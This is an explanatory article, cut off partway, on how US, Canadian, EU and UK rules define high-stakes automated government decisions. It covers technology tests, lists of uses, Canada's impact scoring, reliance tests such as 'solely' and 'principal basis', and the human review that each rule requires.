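# High-stakes automated decisions in government and military AI: how they are defined and what human review follows

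## Automated decisions, stakes and human review: the basic terms

An automated decision is one that software makes, or shapes through a score, flag, ranking or recommendation. Government agencies and armed forces use such software for decisions in which a mistake can deprive someone of income, freedom or life. Many of their rules require a person to check the software's output in these cases. The requirement rarely covers all software and all decisions, and usually depends on whether a use fits a written definition. These definitions differ considerably between rules.

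Four kinds of decision recur in the rules and in disputes about them. Before a military strike, software searches imagery for possible targets. The Pentagon's Maven system detects and identifies objects in pictures and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US congressional watchdog. For benefit payments, software checks whether a claimant qualifies, or still qualifies, and looks for signs of fraud. For detention, it produces a risk assessment of the person whom a judge or an immigration officer may hold. For security clearances, which give people access to classified information, automated checks of criminal and financial records raise alerts for an investigator to follow up.

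No common legal definition of "high-stakes automated decision" exists. The phrase appears in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, where the company rules out such uses of its technology and gives a single example, systems such as "social credit". In the United States, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, found no national act that defines automated administrative decisions, only executive orders and policy documents. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces nearly all definitions of AI in existing or proposed law to four families. One grew out of US defence law, another grew out of the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and a third sets its scope by the impact of the decision rather than technical capability. Different groups also use "autonomous weapons" for different things,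 as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. As a result, one office may regulate a system as an automated decision that another treats as ordinary software.

### Making, recommending and informing

*Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2024) describes government systems that "aid or supplant" human decision-making. Their roles range from aiding to supplanting, and most rules divide that range into three categories.

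Software makes a decision when its output takes effect without anyone's agreement. For example, the online birth registration system in the Australian state of New South Wales can register a birth this way if a parent's submission meets every rule. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) examined 163 automated systems that the state's departments and agencies were using or developing, and note that a person still makes the final decision in most such systems.

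Software recommends when it proposes an answer, such as "ineligible" or "high risk", that an official can adopt or reject. It informs when it only provides material for the official's own judgment. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by Starr, the chief information officer of the US government's personnel office, gives an example of informing in which AI highlights the lines of a résumé that bear on a job's minimum qualifications and the official considers the whole application.

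The line between informing a decision and making one can be unclear. A summary that leaves out the one document in a claimant's favour only informs the official, but it may determine the outcome. A score effectively becomes a decision when the official refuses everyone above a certain number. Software can also decide by omission, for instance when a fraud filter never passes a file to the person who is supposed to review it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House budget office's memo setting rules for AI in federal agencies, recognises that risk can arise whether the AI "merely informs" a decision or fully automates it, and even when the AI silently declines to act. But the memo's main safeguards apply only where the output is "a principal basis" for the decision, so an agency can acknowledge a risk from software that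 informs a decision and still not have to apply them.

### Approval, supervision and appeal

The human role also varies. An official may have to approve each action before it happens, which is usually called "human in the loop", or may supervise the system as it works with the power to stop it, which is usually called "human on the loop". An official may also hear a complaint afterwards from someone the decision has affected.

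Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from supervision by the person's causal role. A person who approves is in the loop, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person who supervises is on the loop, meaning that the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the higher level, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. The case of an absent official supports their view, because nothing happens under approval while the machine's decision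 goes through under supervision.

An appeal comes after a decision has taken effect, and the decision stands unless someone contests it. Under the budget office memo, people affected by AI-enabled decisions should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". How much this helps depends on whether the person knows about the decision and has the means to object, and on what an official can still put right. An agency can repay a wrongly withheld benefit, though perhaps too late to prevent an eviction. A court can release a detainee but cannot give back the weeks in custody. Nobody can reverse a military strike, which is one reason arguments about weapons concern approval and supervision.

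Appeal also differs from the looser control that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. A manager in this role might notice that a fraud model's error rate has risen and have the model corrected without reopening the case of any family whose payments it stopped.

The type of human review depends on how a system is used rather than on the machine itself. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", according to Just Security, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which is approval rather than monitoring. Armed forces can also move from human control towards monitoring. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader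 role for AI in setting military targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, envisions a change from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring".

Approval is formally the strictest of these arrangements, but Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so the label doesn't show how carefully anyone reviews a case before signing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approval turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows, and supervision relies on vigilance that decays. Military critics worry about speed in particular, and they raised this concern at a September hearing in Washington, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

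### The chain of questions

Rules that require human review differ in wording, but most have the same general form. An official answers up to four questions to determine whether review is required.

1. Does the rule cover the technology? Some rules reach only AI. The US budget office's definition leaves out systems that simply follow rules written by people, whereas Canada's directive for its federal government covers automated decision-making of any kind.
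2. Are the stakes high enough? A rule may list interests, such as health, civil liberties or access to housing, or it may list sensitive uses.
3. Does the decision rest enough on the machine? The threshold may be that the output is a principal basis for the decision or, in European data protection law, that the decision is "based solely on automated processing".
4. Is the use outside every exemption and waiver? Common exemptions cover pilot projects and national security systems, meaning government information systems for intelligence, military or similar work. A waiver is formal permission to use a covered system without one or more of the required safeguards.

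The review duty applies only if each answer is yes. Some rules drop a question. The US weapons directive, for example, has no separate test of stakes because it is about weapons. Other rules add a presumption. US agencies, for example, must treat AI used for certain listed purposes as "high-impact AI", which triggers the safeguards, unless an official documents why the AI does not meet the definition.

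The chain is a logical conjunction, so the safeguards apply only if the answer to every question is yes. Adding a question can therefore only narrow a rule or leave its reach unchanged. In a dispute, anyone who wants the safeguards to apply has to win on every question, while an agency that would rather avoid them needs a negative answer to only one.

In a hypothetical case, a national agency pays a disability allowance and uses a model trained on past files to estimate which recipients no longer qualify. An officer stops payments to anyone who scores above a set threshold and gives the score as the reason. The model is AI, the allowance is most of the recipient's income, the score is the main basis for the decision, and the agency uses the model nationwide without a waiver. The case meets all four conditions, so the agency owes the recipient human review.

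Now the agency replaces the model with a checklist that its own staff wrote. Anyone with savings above a limit and no medical letter in the past two years loses the allowance. Software applies the checklist, and the officer signs as before. A rule that covers only AI no longer applies, so the duty disappears, even though the recipient loses the same money and the officer checks no more than before.

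The recipient of a decision may still have some protection when the tool is not classed as high-impact, since other laws can require an appeal whatever software is used. Kupor (2026), the head of the US personnel office, stresses this for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. A finding that a tool is not high-impact "changes nothing else", and existing routes for reconsideration must stay open. The finding removes additional requirements, such as testing before deployment and a written assessment of the tool's effects.

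### Two errors

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition under-inclusive if it omits cases it should include, which makes the regulation less effective. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the regulation's purpose. In the European Union, over-inclusion can violate the principle that public measures must be proportionate. Schuett argues that existing definitions of AI have both problems. They are broad enough to cover programs that play games, and some exclude any system that fails to achieve its goals, such as a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians.

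The New South Wales study gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Bello y Villarino and colleagues had enough information to classify 113 of their systems both by risk, under the state's own framework, and by technology, under the EU's definition of AI:

| | Counts as AI | Does not count as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 20 | 29 |
| No elevated risk | 30 | 34 |

A rule that applied to all AI and nothing else would have covered 50 of these systems, 30 of them low-risk, and missed 29 of the 49 that seemed to need attention. Adding a test for stakes would exempt the 30 but still not cover the 29, many of which follow fixed rules, like the checklist in the invented case. The counts are approximate, because one researcher rated the systems from short descriptions, and a second evaluator who rated 34 of them for risk agreed on only 18. In most of the disagreements, one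 of the two could not tell how risky the system was. The study does not show that any of the 29 harmed anyone. Public registers of government algorithms can have the same gap. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that a definition limited to AI may leave out rule-based scoring and eligibility systems.

Agencies and their critics weigh the two errors differently, largely because the errors harm different people. Over-inclusion takes up an agency's staff time and delays its work. Starr notes that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and that an employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse while others benefit from a faster process. Many people in that position "freeze", which hurts applicants as well as the agency. Critics are more concerned with under-inclusion, which harms people the tool wrongly screened out, who may never learn that software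 played a part. *What's in a Name?*, a survey of definitions by the US privacy group EPIC, favours a broad definition even though users of simple tools might have to comply, because a less complex system can be just as harmful or inaccurate. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly complains in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still fall outside the high-impact label.

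How much over-inclusion matters depends largely on how heavy the safeguards are. Anex-Ries and Kupor agree that the label does not prohibit a tool, but it does trigger US safeguards that include an impact assessment, a reviewer from outside the development team and continued monitoring. That is a lot of work for a tool that only drafts job advertisements, and much easier to justify for one that ranks the applicants. Starr's complaint is also partly about uncertainty, which is a different problem from breadth. Staff who freeze "absent clear policy" would benefit from a precise definition whether it was wide or narrow, and Schuett lists precision as a separate requirement.

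## Which technologies and which decisions count

When the agency in the disability example replaced its model with a checklist, the rule on AI stopped applying because the checklist had not learned from data. Technology tests differ mainly on whether a program must have learned its behaviour to count, which the United States requires and Canada does not.

### Rules for AI and rules for any system

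The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo of April 2025, M-25-21, takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the 2019 defence authorisation act and adds guidance on how to interpret it. Machine learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI count as AI. Robotic process automation (software that repeats clerical steps such as copying figures between forms) does not, nor does any other system whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". OMB also warns agencies against excluding a system because it is technically simple or because a person oversees it.

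Whether a program counts as AI therefore depends on where its rule came from. Suppose an agency's program stops an allowance once a claimant's savings pass $2,000. The program is AI if software found that figure by searching past files for the cut-off that best separated valid claims from invalid ones, but not if staff chose it, even though both versions would make the same decision about every claimant. A model with three learned coefficients counts, while a program with ten thousand handwritten rules does not. It is unclear whether the memo counts an ordinary program as AI if staff copied its rule from a trained model.

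Learned systems need more testing than handwritten rules, but that is no reason to withhold an impact assessment or human review from people who lose income under a handwritten rule. Such a rule can also be wrong for a great many people at once, as Australia's Robodebt scheme was when it raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's income. The case for drawing the line here is still reasonable, because nobody writes a learned rule and an agency may have to test it on many cases to find out what it does. Officials can read and publish a rule they wrote, and a claimant's lawyer can compare it with the statute.

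M-25-21 also excludes everyday software from its definition of an "AI system". The definition, which comes from the Advancing American AI Act, leaves out "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors and map navigation. But an official can ask a word processor to summarise an asylum file. The exclusion probably doesn't exempt that use, because OMB defines high-impact AI as "AI with an output" that serves as a principal basis for certain decisions, not as an "AI system", which is a narrower term. On that wording, the product counts once officials rely on its output heavily enough. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report any high-impact use individually.

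The memo applies to the AI function, not to the whole information system around it. If a benefits system combines a learned fraud score with hand-coded eligibility rules, only the fraud score can trigger the safeguards.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds about 97 federal institutions, instead covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists rules, regression, machine learning and generative AI among the techniques that count, along with robotic process automation, which the US memo excludes by name. A system that only gives an officer a score, a summary of the file or information matched from several databases also counts. The disability checklist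 would count because the staff who wrote it used their own judgment to choose the criteria.

Canada's directive still excludes some rule-based programs, namely those that only automate a calculation or apply straightforward criteria already set out in law. The guide's example is a program that limits eligibility to people aged 18 or over when the regulation clearly says so. If Parliament had written the savings limit and the medical letter into a statute, the disability checklist could be excluded too. The reasoning is that the law leaves no judgment for the software to replace, so a complaint about the rule should go to the legislature. This reasoning works less well for mistakes of fact. A program can apply a clear age limit to the wrong date of birth, and the person it turns away needs a human check as much as anyone else.

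The US memo, M-25-21, does not cover rule-based programs, which the New South Wales study suggests could be a large omission. Canada's directive does not cover AI that makes no administrative decision about anyone, such as software that supports policy choices. It would ordinarily exclude software that steers a vehicle too, though the US memo covers AI in that role. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) criticises "critical gaps" in the oversight of advanced AI and asks for mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The Canadian government replies in part that other requirements on security, privacy and information management still apply to systems outside the directive, and that departments should consider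 following the directive voluntarily.

A broad test for which technologies count also covers a lot of harmless software, such as a tool that sorts applications for a minor permit. Whether such a test is workable depends on how well a country then measures the stakes, which rule-makers do by listing uses, describing effects, or adding up a score.

### Lists of uses

Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it falls into one of fifteen listed categories and its output is a principal basis for the decision. Several categories concern physical danger, including the safety functions of critical infrastructure, the movement of robots and vehicles, hazardous chemicals, and the use of force that could seriously injure people. Others concern official power over individuals. In law enforcement, these include risk assessments, the identification of suspects, crime forecasts, facial matching,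 and decisions about bail or parole. In immigration, they include risk assessments of people who seek to enter or stay. For benefits, the list covers applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties, so it includes the disability model from the earlier example. For federal employees, it covers decisions from screening before hiring to dismissal.

The last category is translation, where the result is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. A mistranslated answer in an asylum interview can settle the case, but few officials would think of translation software as a basis for decisions. A list works better than a general definition here because its drafters considered this use in advance, and an official with no time to think about it only has to look it up.

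OMB describes its list of presumed high-impact uses as not exhaustive and tells agencies to base the final decision on the general definition of high-impact AI. A use missing from the list may still qualify, and an agency can rebut the presumption for a listed use in writing. The list therefore mainly determines when an agency has to justify its decision.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The earlier memo had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, each with its own list. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the new guidance combines them into the single high-impact category. The lists mostly cover the same uses, but the 2024 lists also named the integrity of elections and the detection of people's emotions, which the 2025 list does not. An agency that uses AI to judge whether a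 traveller is lying may well still have to apply the safeguards, because the general definition or the category for immigration risk assessments could cover that use. But if no category fits, the agency does not have to record why it thinks the definition does not apply.

The administration justified the revision as a way to speed up AI adoption. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies faced "a widening gap in adopting AI", largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement (White House, 2025). Lynne Parker of the White House science office likewise said the memos would remove unnecessary restrictions. These are general arguments for lighter duties and fewer procedures, and they give no reason to add a particular use to the list or remove it. The revised list kept nearly all the old subjects, which suggests that both memos'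 drafters largely agreed about which decisions were serious.

The European Union relies more heavily on a list. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk mainly through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for example, the annex includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for public assistance, or to reduce or revoke it. The disability model would also be on this list, but the checklist would again be excluded because the Act regulates only AI.

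The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act's consolidated text gives the date currently in force.

A list's drafters cannot foresee every use. The AI Act allows the Commission to add new uses, but only within the eight existing areas. M-25-21 avoids the problem by keeping its list open, which makes it somewhat less certain what the memo covers. Lists can also include trivial cases. The US category for federal employment includes the "reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams", which could cover a tool that rearranges next week's shifts.

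Supporters of lists can fairly argue that certainty is worth a few trivial inclusions. An official can find "pretrial detention" on a list without estimating how much harm detention does. A fixed list also gives an agency less room to argue that the label doesn't apply than a test based on a word like "significant" does.

### Effects on protected interests

The general definition in M-25-21 works by describing effects. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

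1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
2. access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
3. the ability to obtain essential resources or services from the government;
4. people's health and safety;
5. public safety or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

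The definition protects more than the people who receive official decisions. The first three interests can belong to "an individual or entity", so a company refused a critical government service can count, and the sixth protects the government's own property and secrets. The four adjectives are joined by "or", so a legal effect is enough, however small. On a literal reading, an error that cuts a monthly benefit by ten dollars meets the stakes test because it changes what the government legally owes someone.

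Effects with no legal force are harder to classify. An airport system might send a traveller to a second inspection, where an officer finds nothing and lets the traveller go an hour later. The traveller's legal status has not changed, so the agency has to decide whether the delay was "material" or "significant". It might answer differently for a traveller whom the system selects on every trip. The definition does not specify whether agencies should count the effect of one decision or the accumulated effect of many.

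European data protection law has used an effect test for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, calls decisions that meet these criteria "qualifying" automated decision-making and traces the provision to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which long predates governments' use of modern machine learning. The test names no technology or sector, so it can last without an updated list. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) gives creditworthiness checks before a loan and automated aptitude tests in recruitment as typical uses of automated decision-making, and the test can also apply to a welfare office's decisions.

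The word "similarly" sets the European threshold. A non-legal effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one, so losing a job opportunity may qualify and seeing a badly chosen advertisement normally would not. M-25-21 lists "significant" alongside "material" without requiring that comparison, which in principle makes the US stakes test wider. Both tests still require an official or a court to judge how serious a consequence is, and reasonable people will judge it differently.

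Triage shows the difficulty. Suppose the disability agency keeps its officers in charge of every decision but uses software to choose which 500 of its 10,000 recipients to investigate first. The sorting itself takes away no one's benefits, but those 500 people must find their papers and answer questions while the others are left alone. If a systematic fault makes the software select one group more often, officers will find more errors in that group simply because they look there more. An agency can argue that the effect comes only later, when an officer decides. Canada's scope guide rules out much of that argument because it treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. It also covers software that triages applications by machine-defined criteria or uses biometrics to target people for extra scrutiny.

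An effect test applied to one person at a time also misses harms that spread thinly over a group. Software that forecasts crime may send more patrols to one district without any decision about a particular resident. The US list includes crime forecasting in law enforcement, so agencies must at least initially presume that it is high-impact if they act mainly on the forecast. The best argument for combining a definition with a list, as M-25-21 does, is that the definition can cover uses nobody listed, while the list can cover uses whose effects on any one person are hard to identify. The combination still produces only one label, so a system that decides on loans for small equipment purchases is classed as high-impact along with one that assesses prisoners for parole.

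### Canada's score

Canada instead assigns each system one of four impact levels. Before a department puts an automated decision system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that determines the level. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description of the questionnaire, sets out the scoring, which was last updated in May 2026. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

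Officials begin with 65 questions about risk. Each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the points fall into six areas:

| Area | Examples of what it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | what it can do, who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
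| Decision | the kind of decision and the business it belongs to | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | rights, health, income, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | personal information, security classification, sources | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The sum is the raw impact score. Officials then answer 41 more questions about safeguards, such as whom they consulted, how they test data for bias, and whether people can challenge a decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 available points, or 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score is the same as the raw score.

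The last step is to turn the current score into a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% is Level I ("little to no impact"), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high). Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025, Level I decisions often have brief and reversible effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual ones. The level determines which duties apply, and in the 2023 text a person had to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

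An invented case shows how much can depend on one answer. A Canadian department plans a disability model like the one in the earlier example. Its answers score 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 27 for impact and 27 for data, for a raw score of 87. It also has 61 points for safeguards. Three of the raw points come from answering "yes" to whether the system will replace a decision a person would otherwise make. The department could change that answer to "no" by redesigning the process so that an officer decides each case with the model's help. Or it could keep the original design and earn one more point for safeguards, perhaps by consulting an outside group.

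| Version | Raw score | Safeguard points | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 87 | 61 | 87 | 51.5% | III |
| One risk answer changes | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| One more safeguard point | 87 | 62 | 73.95 | 43.8% | II |

Either change moves the system down a level. The redesign lowers it to Level II because an officer now decides, but if the 2023 duties apply, the directive does not require an officer to decide at Level II. Removing the officer later would change how the system works and so call for a new assessment, which would return the system to Level III. The protection therefore depends on the department redoing the assessment.

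The extra safeguard point offsets just over 13 points of risk because the deduction is all or nothing. Every raw score from 87 to 99 drops from Level III to Level II once a department passes the 80% mark. A system with the deduction needs nearly 90% of all possible risk points to remain at Level IV. The secretariat does not lower a system's level for measures that a department adopts because that level requires them, and only a new assessment with updated information can change the level.

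The weights are also open to question. The data area is worth slightly more than the impact area. A decision that scored the maximum on every question about the decision and its impact, because it was irreversible and devastating to health, income and rights, would have 60 points out of 169, or about 36%, which is only Level II. The other four areas would have to add about 27 points to bring it to Level III. Supporters can answer that data and design affect how likely a serious error is, and that few systems with such grave effects would score close to zero elsewhere. That is probably right for a learned model with sensitive personal data, but less clearly right for a simple rule that uses two facts about a person, which is the sort of program Canada's technology test deliberately covers.

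Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorted old recalculations of employment insurance claims by whether the benefit rate would rise, fall or stay the same, so that the department could close the unchanged cases. The system scored 27 on an early version of the assessment questionnaire, which placed it at Level II. Of those 27 points, 14 came from seven questions about data, three from public scrutiny of the programme, and three from the fact that the system replaced a human decision.

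The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which scored one point. In the worst case it described, the model would close the file of a claimant who deserved more money, at an estimated loss of $300 at the median or $900 on average. The department also answered "no" when asked whether clients in this line of business were particularly vulnerable, although they had claimed insurance for loss of work. Neither answer is absurd, since the claims were old and no longer active, but another official could have answered both differently. The department put the probability of a change at around 10% and the model's accuracy in identifying claims with no change at 90%. If the 10% refers to all the old claims, closing every file unread would have been right about as often, but the form had no question about that comparison.

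The current instructions bias scores downward, because officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points. A department that has not studied how its system affects disabled people may therefore score lower than one that studied the matter and found a problem. The rule makes sense early in design, when many facts are missing and the department still has to repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, but it is a poor rule for anything still unknown at the second assessment.

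Defenders of the score can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the score is visible. Departments must publish the final results, so an outsider can find the disputed answer and the points it received. In the Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, a public prototype of the questionnaire, the code even includes the weight of each answer. In a sample question, "yes" is worth three points and "no" is worth zero. By contrast, when an agency finds that an effect is not "significant", there may be no intermediate steps to inspect. The sharp thresholds are also a weaker objection than they seem, because every stakes test has a threshold somewhere, and four levels at least allow the duties to increase in steps.

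The score can also reflect how a department limits its software. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* reports that the tool that helps process passports was assessed as having little to no impact on Canadians. Officers still handle first-time applications, children's applications and complex files, and only an officer can refuse, cancel or revoke a passport. A list that included "passport decisions" would put this tool in the same category as one that refused applications by itself.

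Levels from different years are not directly comparable, because the government keeps revising the questions. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a review for the World Privacy Forum, reports that bodies from the employment department to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have used the process, and that the process has changed. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government added questions in 2023 on the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities, and more detailed ones in June 2025 on systems, algorithms and impacts. Because the level depends on the score as a share of the maximum, added questions can change which level a given number of points produces. In the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a second employment insurance system scored 30 on a later version of the form, three points more than the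 backlog model, and was rated Level I.

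## How much of the decision the machine must make

Even when the technology and the stakes qualify, human review usually depends on a reliance test, which sets how much the decision must rely on the software's output. The thresholds vary widely. The narrowest rules exempt a decision if one official has a chance to intervene, while the broadest cover any tool that shapes the outcome, even if a conscientious person makes the final decision.

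The wordings also differ in whether they depend on the person's work or the machine's influence. Enough human work always exempts a decision from a rule about "solely" automated decisions. Phrases such as "a principal basis" or "materially influencing" concern the machine's output, which may matter a great deal even when the person has also done real work. Much of the dispute over the US hiring memo of August 2026 is about whether an official's work can cancel the output's influence.

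### "Solely" and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing". Taken literally, this wording lets an organisation avoid the article simply by putting a clerk at the end of the process. The UK deliberately uses a test this narrow for its intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer had that opportunity, even if the officer never used it.

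The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) greatly broadened the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the Wiesbaden court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

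The CJEU treated the "decision", the word "solely" and the effect on the person as three separate conditions of Article 22. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated credit score. The score met the "solely" condition because SCHUFA produced it automatically. It met the effect condition because the bank drew strongly on it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in itself where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

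The court thus did not change the meaning of "solely", but it treated an earlier step, SCHUFA's calculation of the score, as the decision. The involvement of bank staff therefore no longer matters to the "solely" condition. How far the bank relies on the score now counts towards the effect condition.

The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally could not because it did not have the information. As an automated decision, the score is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

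Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. Another court might find that a bank refuses only 60% of low scorers, and the CJEU set no threshold for when a score plays a determining role. The CJEU also stressed that three parties were involved. An agency that both calculates the score and acts on it has the information the bank lacked, but it has as much to gain as SCHUFA did from calling its score merely preparatory, so the ruling probably applies to it too.

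Later decisions have mostly concerned what follows once Article 22 applies. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people in OQ's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber just under €825 million (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), Uber's process automatically suspended drivers with low ratings or suspected fraud and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. On those facts the software acted by itself, so the case offers little guidance on how much human participation would have been enough.

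### No meaningful human involvement

Regulators had already rejected the idea that a clerk's signature is enough. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions "may effectively be classed as solely automated", according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The legal problem comes from the missing evidence of assessment, since an official may often agree with a good system and be right each time.

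A version of this idea has been part of UK law since 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

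The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, says reviewers need the authority to change the decision, training in the system's logic and limitations, and access to the relevant data, and must step in while the outcome can still change. The ICO applies these criteria to every decision, so if an official checks one case in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. Building the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement, and organisations should keep a record of what the person did. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

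In its draft, the ICO does not treat the automatic application of a simple rule as a decision by the system if a person set the rule beforehand, as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept. The agency with the disability checklist could argue that its staff made the real decision when they chose the savings limit. This argument has some force because the ICO's example of an automated benefits decision involves profiling.

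UK law also restricts solely automated decisions less than EU law does. They are generally lawful as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so a disability agency would still face them. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament that for all other data the change removes people's right not to be subject to significant decisions made by computers without meaningful human involvement. A strict definition of involvement therefore protects people less than it seems to, because failing to meet it no longer makes most decisions unlawful.

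### Principal basis and the hiring memo

M-25-21 does not define "principal basis", and OMB's two remarks on the phrase suggest different readings. A footnote notes that AI may be part of the process behind a serious decision without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. The main text adds that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". OMB also wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision could have more than one.

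Kupor's memo of 27 August 2026 gives a working definition of the phrase for federal hiring. Starr explains that the personnel office had found agencies "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Government Executive (2026) notes that the government had lost thousands of workers the year before. The memo has limited legal weight. M-25-21 prevails in any conflict, and applicants gain no enforceable right. The assessments are the personnel office's own views, developed in consultation with OMB.

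Kupor's central instruction is that the inquiry is "functional, not formal", so an agency should identify what actually justifies a decision in the documented workflow. An AI output may be a principal basis for the decision even if a person formally approves the result, but not if it merely informs a decision that the record independently justifies.

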